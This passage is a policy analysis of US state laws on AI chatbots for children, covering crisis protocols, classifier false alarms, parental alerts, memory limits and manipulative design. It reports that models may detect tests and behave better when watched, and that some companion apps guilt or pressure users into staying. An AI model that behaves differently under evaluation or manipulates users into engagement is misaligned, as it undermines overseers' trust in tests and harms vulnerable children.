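Child advocates, by contrast, said the bill required too little. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego wanted it to cover "substantial" emotional harm as well as severe harm, and Children Now also objected to the limit. A law can use different thresholds for different purposes. Requiring operators to study moderate harm would be a small burden, even if families could sue only over severe harm. Keeping the higher threshold for lawsuits would address an argument its supporters can make, that almost any chatbot will upset some child and a company shouldn't be sued each time.

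The institute also wanted assessments to consider whether an AI could recognise a test and "cheat". Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, 30,000 clean conversations would be much less reassuring. Operators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with anonymised conversations from actual use, though the final law no longer requires them to consider that data.

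## What a chatbot must do when a child discloses self-harm or suicidal thoughts

Even a chatbot that has passed thousands of tests will receive messages from children who want to die. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people. Both figures include adults. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate or a separate one for teenagers.

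A self-harm disclosure is a message that reveals suicidal thoughts or plans, or self-injury. State laws require operators to have a crisis protocol, a written procedure for detecting and responding to such messages.

### Following one message through the system

Suppose a 15-year-old has used a chatbot for homework all year. One night in April she writes, "doesn't matter if i fail, i won't be here in june anyway". She may be moving house or thinking of suicide.

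The system first has to detect the message. The model that writes the replies may recognise the danger, since it receives the conversation so far. Some operators also run a classifier, a separate model that sorts messages into "at risk" and "not at risk", usually by scoring each one and flagging those above a threshold. A classifier keeps working when the main model is far into a role-play, but one that checks single messages could easily label the girl's sentence "not at risk" because it resembles a remark about exams. The main model has more context, though a long, friendly conversation can make it less reliable. In the SAFE-Teen tests, models missed about half of the indirect signs of suicide risk.

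If she then says the line comes from a play she is writing, the chatbot can talk about the scene, withhold anything dangerous and ask whether any of it is about her. It can do this without determining whether her explanation is true. Accepting such explanations outright may mean missing a real disclosure, as allegedly happened with Adam Raine, but always rejecting them would mean treating every child who really is writing a play as suicidal.

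Signs of danger can also be spread across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short model-written notes on earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 50% in long test conversations and by 39% in tests that spanned several conversations. It gives no starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how many failures remain. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a wrong note could distort replies to a child for as long as ChatGPT keeps it.

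Next, the system has to judge how serious the danger is. Clinicians often use a short set of questions, such as the Columbia scale, which runs from a wish to be dead to intent, planning and recent action. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but most of the models in SAFE-Teen failed to check for intent and injury after a disclosure of self-harm.

Even complete answers to questions about suicide risk are poor predictors. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has told clinicians since 2022 not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and grading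 replies is probably easier than judging how much danger a person is in.

The reply reaches the girl within seconds, before any person could review the case. Evidence suggests that asking about suicide does not plant the idea, though many adults fear it will. In 2005 Madelyn Gould and colleagues published a trial with 2,342 students at six New York high schools, in which only some of the students answered questions about suicide in a first survey. Two days later, those students were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. A good reply would therefore ask the girl plainly whether she is thinking about suicide.

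The chatbot should also refer the child to a crisis service. In the United States this is usually 988, the national suicide and crisis line, which people can call, text or message online. But a referral is easy to ignore, especially the tenth time. Doctors similarly ignore many software warnings about risky prescriptions. A 2006 review found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Doctors may ignore warnings for different reasons than teenagers do, but a message that looks the same every time probably loses its effect on both.

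A child who discloses self-harm or suicidal thoughts may ask about quadratic equations a few minutes later. The chatbot may then return to its usual manner, because the disclosure is now a few lines in a long text and the latest request is about maths. To prevent this, the software has to record the disclosure and keep its more careful settings on. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often ended their replies with follow-up questions that encouraged more chatting instead of handing the user over to a person.

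Escalation means passing the case to a person, such as a reviewer, a parent, a crisis counsellor or the emergency services. It fails if nobody is available to review the alarm or if the operator has no contact details for a parent. A false age on the child's account can also prevent it. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

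Finally, the operator has to decide which records to keep. Useful records would include the messages, the classifier's scores, the referrals and the time of any alert. Without them, a family can't find out what happened. But they also contain what many children said when they were most distressed, and a hacker or a parent in a custody dispute might try to get them.

### Why most alarms are false

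Suicidal planning is rare in any given week, so even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. For example, a chatbot might have 1 million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. If its classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it misses 150 people at risk. It also raises 1,350 correct alarms and 9,985 false ones, so only about 12% of its alarms are right.

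In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the share of them the classifier catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when the danger is rarer. For at least half the alarms to be correct in this example, the classifier could wrongly flag at most about 0.135% of the other users. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

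The operator can't avoid the trade-off by moving the threshold. The table uses invented but plausible error rates for the same million users.

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (catches 97%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1,455 | 45 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Low (90%, 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High (70%, 0.1%) | 1,050 | 450 | about 1,000 | 51% |
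| Very high (40%, 0.01%) | 600 | 900 | about 100 | 86% |

Lowering the threshold from high to low finds 300 more people and adds about 30 false alarms for each. Lowering it again to very low finds another 105, with about 380 extra false alarms for each.

The right threshold for an alarm depends on the response it triggers. Showing a crisis number to 50,000 people who don't need it does little harm, so the threshold for a referral can be very low. Falsely alerting 50,000 parents would do much more harm, and sending the police to that many homes would be reckless. A sensible protocol therefore has several thresholds, with the highest for the most intrusive response. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepts occasional false alarms and would rather alert parents than stay silent.

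False alarms also build up over time. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the other users each week, independently of earlier weeks, about 41% of them will cause at least one false alarm within a year. In practice, the false alarms would probably cluster. A girl who writes horror stories might cause a dozen while most users cause none, and her parents would learn to ignore the alerts, including a correct one.

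Human review can remove many false alarms. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct alarms in the first example and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the system would catch only 81% of the people at risk. Reviewing 11,335 alarms at five minutes each would take about 24 full-time staff, and a chatbot with a billion weekly users would need about 24,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. An operator with few reviewers has to set a high threshold for alarms, let cases wait or leave more decisions to software.

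The 0.15% figure is uncertain because OpenAI estimated it with detection systems that also make mistakes. The share among teenagers may well be higher. In a 2023 government survey, about a fifth of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the previous year. If 1% of users were at risk in a given week, 48% of the first classifier's alarms would be correct.

### What the state laws require

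Most state crisis rules require a referral and little else. Adam's Law adds duties for the most dangerous cases from 1 July 2027.

| Law | Response to a disclosure | Further duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Make reasonable efforts to detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | None on reporting |
| California, SB 243 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Publish the protocol, and report each year from July 2027 |
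| Oregon, SB 1546 | Detect it and immediately connect the user to 988 or an equivalent | Protect minors further, and report referral data |
| California, Adam's Law | Give timely support and a clear referral | Alert a linked parent or offer a direct route to a crisis line if the threat is credible and imminent |

The first three laws protect users of any age. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol to stop it producing suicidal content. The protocol must include a referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". An operator could argue that the girl who said she "won't be here in june" has not expressed any of these. New York's wording has the same weakness, because it requires only reasonable efforts to detect such expressions. Washington's 2026 law makes clear that a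 protocol must also cover eating disorders.

SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish the data. Each report must state how many crisis referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols, without any personal information. The count will be hard to interpret, because 40 referrals could all have gone to one child, and an operator whose chatbot missed 39 of 40 children would report only one. It also won't show whether anyone contacted a crisis line. The reports would be more useful if they included how many separate users received a referral, how many followed it, and how many disclosures the system missed in a sample checked by clinicians.

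SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name any. Clinics can use validated questionnaires, but far less research supports inferring suicidal thoughts from a conversation about something else, such as homework.

Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) says that sending referral data to the Oregon Health Authority will let the state measure the impact of its safeguards. Lines for Life, a nonprofit that championed the bill and runs a crisis service for teenagers, is right to want the data. But the data will measure only the companies' activity unless the state can link referrals to what happened afterwards.

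In the text of Adam's Law that CalMatters publishes, the stronger duty begins when the operator itself concludes that the danger of a child's suicide or self-harm is "credible and imminent". The operator must then take at least one of two steps. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator can notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and must tell the child it is doing so. Or it can give the child "streamlined access" to 988 or a similar line, for instance through a button that places the call.

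An operator can therefore comply with the button alone, even when a linked parent is at home with the child. This leaves room for families where an alert would be dangerous, but it also lets a company avoid the cost of reviewers and alerts. The duty applies only when the operator judges a threat credible and imminent, so a company that rarely does so will rarely have to act. A court could review that judgement after a death. A rule requiring operators to look for such threats with reasonable care would have made the duty harder to avoid.

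Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns with a professional or another appropriate adult. If ChatGPT replied as the Raine family alleges when Adam wanted to leave a sign for his family, that reply would be a clear example of such discouragement. Operators must also let outsiders, such as a teacher or a friend's parent, report an incident to them directly. Memory is off by default for children, but a chatbot may still use earlier information to keep a child safe, so something like OpenAI's safety summaries would probably remain lawful.

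If an operator has notified a parent, or knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, Section 21812.5 requires it to preserve the conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. The operator must keep them in a usable, exportable form for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time. This would have helped families such as Sewell Setzer's, whose mother told senators that she couldn't read his last messages.

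The record-keeping rule applies after an operator notifies a parent, but apparently not after it offers a button to call 988. An operator that chooses the button may therefore not have to preserve any records unless it later learns that the child was hurt. Once an operator knows of serious self-harm, it must notify a parent "if practicable", but this clause doesn't repeat the exception for children whom an alert would endanger. The legislature should add that exception, because telling an abusive parent is still dangerous after the child has been injured.

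### What the companies do now

OpenAI has described its system in the most detail. According to *Introducing parental controls*, software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small, specially trained team reviews the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says the alerts now cover disordered eating too. An alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include support resources, but never includes the conversation. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

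Either the teenager or the parent can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian.

Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult can nominate another adult for the company to alert. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. OpenAI's help page on alerts about teenagers doesn't mention such a warning to the user. Adam's Law will require one whenever an operator alerts a parent about an imminent threat.

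Common Sense Media received only four alerts in all its testing of ChatGPT. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks, and the psychiatrists judged that 541 of them called for a crisis resource. The testers received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious, and received two alerts within an hour of testing on those subjects. No later disclosure on that account triggered another alert. Neither of the two alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was minutes or days old.

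The testers inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. This could be right, but four alerts on two accounts are weak evidence. OpenAI pointed out that alerts take time to start working on newly linked accounts, but that delay can't explain an alert that came three days late. For comparison, Common Sense Media found that explicit disclosures to some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

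The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive or how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI could answer much of this from its own records.

Other companies rely more on referrals. Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude to under-18s, said in December 2025 that a classifier checks conversations in its app for signs of suicide risk and displays a banner with local crisis services. In April 2026 Google announced a panel in Gemini that lets a user reach a crisis line with one tap and stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Keeping the panel visible is a good way to handle conversations that resume as before, because the user can still reach the crisis line even if the model changes the subject.

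Meta said in 2025 that it was training its chatbots to send teenagers to expert resources instead of discussing suicide or self-harm with them. In February 2026 it said it was also building alerts for parents about such conversations. Character.AI relies on its crisis-line pop-up and its ban on open-ended chat for minors.

### Whether a referral leads to a call

Most people who see a crisis number probably don't use it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of referrals on Koko, a peer-support app whose classifiers identified posts by people in crisis. In the trial, published by Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues in 2019, only 21.8% of those people said they were "very likely" to use the services the app offered. The most common reasons for not using them were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

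Half of the participants also received a short automated exchange that asked what was stopping them and responded to their answer. Among those who replied to a follow-up a few hours later, people who had received the exchange were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. Fewer than half replied, and the result relies on self-reports. Even so, the trial suggests that a chatbot should ask what is putting the child off instead of repeating a crisis line's number. A language model could do this well because it can respond to whatever reason the child gives.

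Children who do make contact often find it helpful. Gould and colleagues analysed surveys from more than 85,000 people who had texted Crisis Text Line, many of them young. Nearly 90% of the suicidal texters said the conversation had helped, and nearly half said they felt less suicidal afterwards. These surveys had no comparison group, and people who left the conversation partway through were probably less likely to respond.

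Lines for Life cites an April 2026 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that linked the launch of 988 to an encouraging 11% fall in youth suicide deaths compared with projections, or nearly 4,400 fewer deaths. Most of the "youth" in the study must have been adults, because the figures imply about 40,000 expected deaths and fewer than 3,000 Americans under 18 die by suicide in a year. Other changes after the pandemic could also explain part of the difference between actual and projected deaths. The study therefore doesn't establish the claim by the head of Lines for Life that "connecting to 988 reduces the risk of suicide", and it didn't test referrals from chatbots.

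### Telling a parent

In a 2019 study by Jason Jones and colleagues of more than 5,000 American adolescents aged 11 to 17 and their parents, about half of the parents whose children had thought of killing themselves didn't know it. A child may have told only a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A parent who knows can stay with the child, remove dangerous items from the home and arrange treatment, none of which a chatbot can do.

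Some children, though, are in danger from a parent. In its alert tests, Common Sense Media included a 14-year-old character who lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Her accounts counted towards the finding that no alerts arrived, but under the exception in Adam's Law, not alerting her father could have been the right decision. An operator would still have had to offer her a direct route to a crisis line.

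An alert can also reveal something that a child has kept from the family, such as their sexual orientation. Even if the alert contains no transcript, a parent who learns that a child is suicidal will ask why. A 2009 study by Caitlin Ryan and colleagues found that lesbian, gay and bisexual young adults whose families had strongly rejected them in adolescence were 8.4 times as likely to have attempted suicide as those who had experienced little rejection. The study relied on participants' memories and can't prove that rejection caused the attempts.

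Children may also confide less if they know a chatbot could alert someone. In a 1997 trial by Carol Ford and colleagues, 562 high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Of the students who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no mention of it. A similar effect seems likely with chatbots, and children can switch apps more easily than doctors. Adam's Law rightly requires operators to warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be told of a danger, but some children will probably respond by choosing their words more carefully or using a chatbot where their account isn't linked.

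Despite these risks, alerts are still justified when a child is in immediate danger. Therapists face the same conflict, and they usually explain at the start that they will keep most things private but will break confidence to prevent serious harm. A chatbot could follow the same rule, with a high threshold for alerts and a check for signs of abuse before it contacts a parent. A lower threshold would be hard to justify, because most alerts would be false and children would learn from each one to say less.

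Letting the child choose the adult might reduce the conflict. In an American trial, 448 adolescents in hospital after suicidal thoughts or attempts received ordinary treatment, either alone or with support from adults they had nominated and the researchers had trained. When Cheryl King and colleagues checked death records 11 to 14 years later, they found 13 deaths among those who had received ordinary treatment alone and 2 among those who had also received the extra support. The numbers are small and include deaths from causes other than suicide, but the result is a good reason to let teenagers nominate an aunt or a teacher in addition to a linked parent. OpenAI already lets adults nominate someone.

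### When to call the emergency services

Adam's Law doesn't require an operator to call the emergency services. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But in August 2025 OpenAI said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal teenager was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents.

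Crisis lines are the closest comparison. Fewer than 2% of contacts with 988 lead to a call to the emergency services. In 2016 Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. The counsellors won the caller's cooperation in staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls and sent help without it in about a quarter. Trained people talking directly to a caller can therefore usually avoid a forced rescue.

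A chatbot's operator is in a worse position to decide. It may know only the user's approximate location, and its reviewers read a transcript instead of talking to the child. If it acts on a false alarm, police may arrive at a frightened teenager's home at night, and some such visits have ended in injury or death. If it waits, a child may die. No trial has compared acting with waiting, and an ethical one is hard to imagine.

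It is probably safest to offer the child a counsellor first, then alert a parent if that is safe, and call the emergency services if an attempt seems to be under way or nobody else can reach the child in time. An operator could also pass such cases to a crisis line, whose staff already make these decisions. The operator would need an agreement with the line in advance, and the line would need enough staff to take the cases.

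### Ending the chat or staying with the child

Some people want a chatbot to stop talking as soon as a child mentions suicide. This would prevent long exchanges like those in the Raine complaint, but it carries the same risk as a bare refusal, which research cited by Cha and colleagues suggests can delay later attempts to get help. The practitioners they interviewed wanted chatbots to help users reach human support.

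Crisis counsellors are trained to stay with a caller until the immediate danger has passed or someone else has taken over. They also use the time for tasks such as agreeing what the caller will do and whom they will contact if suicidal thoughts return. Barbara Stanley and colleagues tested a written plan of this kind, with follow-up phone calls, among 1,640 patients at American veterans' hospitals. Over the next six months, 3.0% of the patients with a plan showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The study wasn't randomised, its patients were adults, and staff made the plans and the calls, so it can't show that a chatbot would achieve the same with a 15-year-old.

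It does suggest what staying in the conversation should involve. After a serious disclosure, the chatbot could drop any role-play, stop introducing other topics and keep the route to a crisis line on the screen. It would help the child contact a person and keep talking with them until they had, without acting as their therapist. Anthropic follows part of this approach. It lets some Claude models end abusive conversations but tells them not to when a user may be at imminent risk of self-harm.

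If the child refuses every suggestion, continuing the conversation may be better than leaving them alone, but the chatbot could also become the reason they don't contact anyone else. Adam's Law requires "timely in-service support" with a referral, but lets the operator decide whether and how to continue the conversation. Operators could run a randomised trial like Koko's to compare ways of continuing after a referral, measuring how many users connect to a crisis line.

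## Limits on emotional attachment, memory and time of use

A crisis protocol takes effect once a child is in danger. California and New York also restrict features that may make a child depend on a chatbot long before then. Memory makes the chatbot seem to know the child, and notifications bring the child back. Flattery makes the conversation pleasant, and romance and claims of feeling can make leaving seem unkind.

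### What the two states restrict

Under Adam's Law, operators that admit children must switch off persistent memory and push notifications by default from 1 July 2027. They must also limit children to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The text that CalMatters publishes also lists 14 behaviours that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent.

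New York's act, S9051B, forbids operators to provide minors with any of 12 categories of "unsafe" feature. It has no default settings. The table covers all 14 behaviours and 12 categories.

| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming human | No claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | No suggestion that it is a human, living or feeling character; no deception about being a machine |
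| Relationship | No romantic interest; no claim to a special understanding of the child | No personal, professional or authority role |
| Opinions and appeals | No rule | No personal opinions or emotional appeals |
| Praise | No excessive flattery | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Emotional support | No encouraging reliance | No unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions |
| Memory | Off by default | No use of health or personal details from an earlier session or from over 12 hours ago |
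| Staying and returning | Time limits; notifications off; no discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns | No putting engagement above safety guardrails |
| Secrecy | No discouraging the child from seeking help; no encouraging the child to evade parental controls or hide use | No encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help |
| Dangerous acts | No encouraging self-harm, drugs, alcohol, disordered eating or harm to others; no unregulated diagnosis or treatment | No promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
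| Sex | No obscene or abuse material, and no depicting anyone in it | No sexually explicit conduct or abuse material |
| Money | No soliciting gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going; limits on advertising | No rule |
| Anything else | No rule | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general lists them |

New York's rules are stricter in two ways. California requires reasonable measures, so an occasional bad reply does not necessarily break the law. New York's definition covers a feature that produces banned output "at any point" in an interaction. California also lets parents turn memory back on, but the act published by the New York State Senate does not.

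It is also vaguer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Read literally, the act stops a chatbot from playing Juliet for an English class, because Juliet is a fictional human with emotions. It could also bar "I think your second title is stronger" as a personal opinion. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she described a narrower aim of ending chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as LaCasse reports. The attorney general's rules could bring the wording closer to that aim.

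### Memory

Users often value a chatbot's memory for the same reason that lawmakers worry about it. Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and characters for *Before Bringing It Up*. One liked being asked whether the jasmine from an earlier chat had dried. Another complained that a character kept returning to a painful experience even when the user tried to change the subject. In Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, teenagers also described memory as part of their relationships with chatbots.

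*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of switching memory off, and it found little effect. The researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how warm the chatbot was and whether it could use earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory 83.6 out of 100 when it was on and 33.0 when it was off. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, but had no effect on wellbeing and mostly none on attachment.

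A warm manner also made chatbots without memory seem 13 points more personal. Switching memory off may therefore have little effect if the chatbot still talks like a devoted friend. But the study lasted four weeks and involved adults, so it can't show how a year of shared history affects a 14-year-old.

California's second reason for restricting memory is that a long history can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. The law seems to allow memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if the operator has effective controls against this weakening. These teenagers can also reopen a stored conversation, provided the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile. A 16-year-old could therefore continue one conversation for months, with much of the intimacy that memory provides. New York's 12-hour rule prevents this.

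But a more serious problem with New York's rule is that it has no exception for safety. As written, the act could prevent an operator from connecting warning signs across several days. If a child disclosed self-harm last week, a chatbot that considered this today would be using health information from an earlier session. California excludes information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory, and New York should do the same.

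Both laws treat memory mainly as something to allow or forbid. Guo and colleagues propose four ways to handle a remembered detail: ignore it, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first. A chatbot tutor could then adapt to a pupil's dyslexia without mentioning it, and never bring up her break-up. Two AI judges preferred replies written this way, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether users do.

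### Notifications and goodbyes

A notification in a character's name can restart a conversation that the child had ended. Evidence on switching notifications off concerns phone notifications in general. In a 2019 experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues with 237 adults in India, people who received their notifications in three daily batches felt better and less distracted, while those who received none became more anxious about missing something. A child may feel less anxious about missing a chatbot's messages than a friend's, but this is a guess. One user interviewed by Guo and colleagues had switched off the chatbot's messages and still used it every day.

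California's default covers only push notifications, so an operator could still send emails. The rule against suggesting that a child needs to return frequently would prohibit the worst of these emails.

Some companion apps also try to stop users from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model chat with six apps for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. The share of replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure, such as "You're leaving already?", was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The average across all six apps is 31%, and the often-quoted 37% excludes Flourish.

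The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing" before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is roughly accurate, but the baseline was very low and the extra time was only 82 seconds.

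Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were polite about it. One reassured a pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Guilt had no measurable effect, but De Freitas and colleagues point out that a single chat may be too brief to create any. Teenagers who have been attached to a chatbot for months could react more strongly.

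California's rule against discouraging breaks is one of the easiest to enforce, because a regulator could repeat this test with a child's account. Flourish's result shows that an operator can comply with the rule.

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

New York's 2025 law requires a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). California's SB 243 set the same interval for users known to be minors and, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required reminders to take a break. Adam's Law replaces these rules with a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", in language that suits a child. Adam's Law gives no interval, but three hours would make little sense with a one-hour session.

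The replacement rule takes effect on 1 July 2027, but the law seems to delete the old rule six months earlier. If so, California will have no reminder rule specifically for minors in the first half of 2027.

Disclosure can change behaviour when it tells people something they didn't know. In a 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, sales calls by a chatbot led to about 80% fewer purchases when it began by saying it was a chatbot. But most companion users already know they are talking to a chatbot. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people benefited similarly from confiding in a partner whether they believed the partner was a chatbot or a person. The teenagers on Reddit felt guilt and grief over chatbots they knew were artificial.

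Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that lonely people may feel worse when told that their only confidant isn't human. Campos-Castillo also notes that a young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality, according to UW-Milwaukee. Reminding a child with that belief that the chatbot exists somewhere else might not help.

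The paper gives reasons for concern but doesn't measure harm, and it calls for research on timing and wording. One message worth testing would tell the child that the program doesn't get lonely and that it's fine to log off, to address any sense of obligation. Both states could allow this message, since it denies that the program has feelings.

### Warmth, romance and flattery

Rules about a chatbot's manner have better experimental support than rules about memory or reminders. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed an interest in the user. Compared with the cold versions, they raised users' sense of being understood by 10 points out of 100 and their sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points. They also increased users' intention to seek AI companionship by nearly 6 points, but did not improve their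 wellbeing.

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Some came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder about leaving it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that warm, emotional conversations produced this pattern in one extra person for every 11 exposed, compared with cold conversations about politics. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it is not a diagnosis.

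People became most attached to moderately warm chatbots, while the warmest put them off. A ban on declarations of love would therefore leave much of the attachment unaddressed. The trial varied all the warm behaviours together, so it can't show whether claims of feeling have more effect than jokes. The results still support restricting such claims, because after a month the warm versions had made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious.

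Flattery is easier to test than warmth. A tester could submit a weak essay that three teachers have graded and compare the chatbot's praise with theirs. California's standard, praise "disproportionate to the context", suits this test better than New York's ban on all flattery, which might discourage companies from letting a chatbot tell a nervous pupil that she has done well.

People can also become reliant without any encouragement. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that after daily personal conversations with an AI, people's preference for human support fell by 10.3% and their preference for AI support rose by 11.6%. Conversations on impersonal topics left these preferences almost unchanged. The AI wasn't a companion app, and nobody had instructed it to give emotional support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) likewise found that talking to an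 AI shifted preferences even among people who hadn't chosen to talk to one. A rule against encouraging reliance can't prevent a shift that comes from being listened to.

### One reply, read two ways

Suppose a 15-year-old writes that her friends have left her out again and that this chat is the only place she feels better. The chatbot replies: "That sounds really hard, and I'm glad you told me. You can talk to me any time. Is there someone at home you'd feel OK telling?"

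A prosecutor could argue that this reply breaks the law. "Glad" attributes an emotion to the chatbot, and "any time" invites her to rely on it for emotional support just after she has said she has nowhere else to go. Under New York law, the same words could count as implying a personal relationship.

The operator's lawyer could answer that "I'm glad" is ordinary politeness and that the reply ends by directing her to a person. Adam's Law expressly allows age-appropriate information about bullying and other unsafe circumstances. A colder reply might have ended the conversation before the chatbot could suggest telling someone.

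Both arguments are reasonable, because the answer depends on the rest of the conversation. The reply is probably helpful on the first night, but "any time" looks much worse on the fortieth, after she has ignored the question about home every time. A tester who scores single replies can't tell these cases apart, and even the clinicians who scored whole conversations for SAFE-Teen often disagreed.

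*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) supports looking for patterns rather than single signs. It examined 114 conversations between adults and chatbots on Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play. At least one sign of emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages, so an alarm triggered by any single sign would go off in most conversations. Language models detected 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily, so automated monitoring seems possible. However, these signs were in what users wrote, while the law concerns what the chatbot does.

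A regulator could make the rule testable by replacing "encouraging reliance" with behavior that testers can measure, such as how often a chatbot offers itself as a source of comfort, how often it suggests talking to a person, and whether it suggests this again after the child declines. The operator in the example could also delete "You can talk to me any time" and lose very little.

### Limits on time

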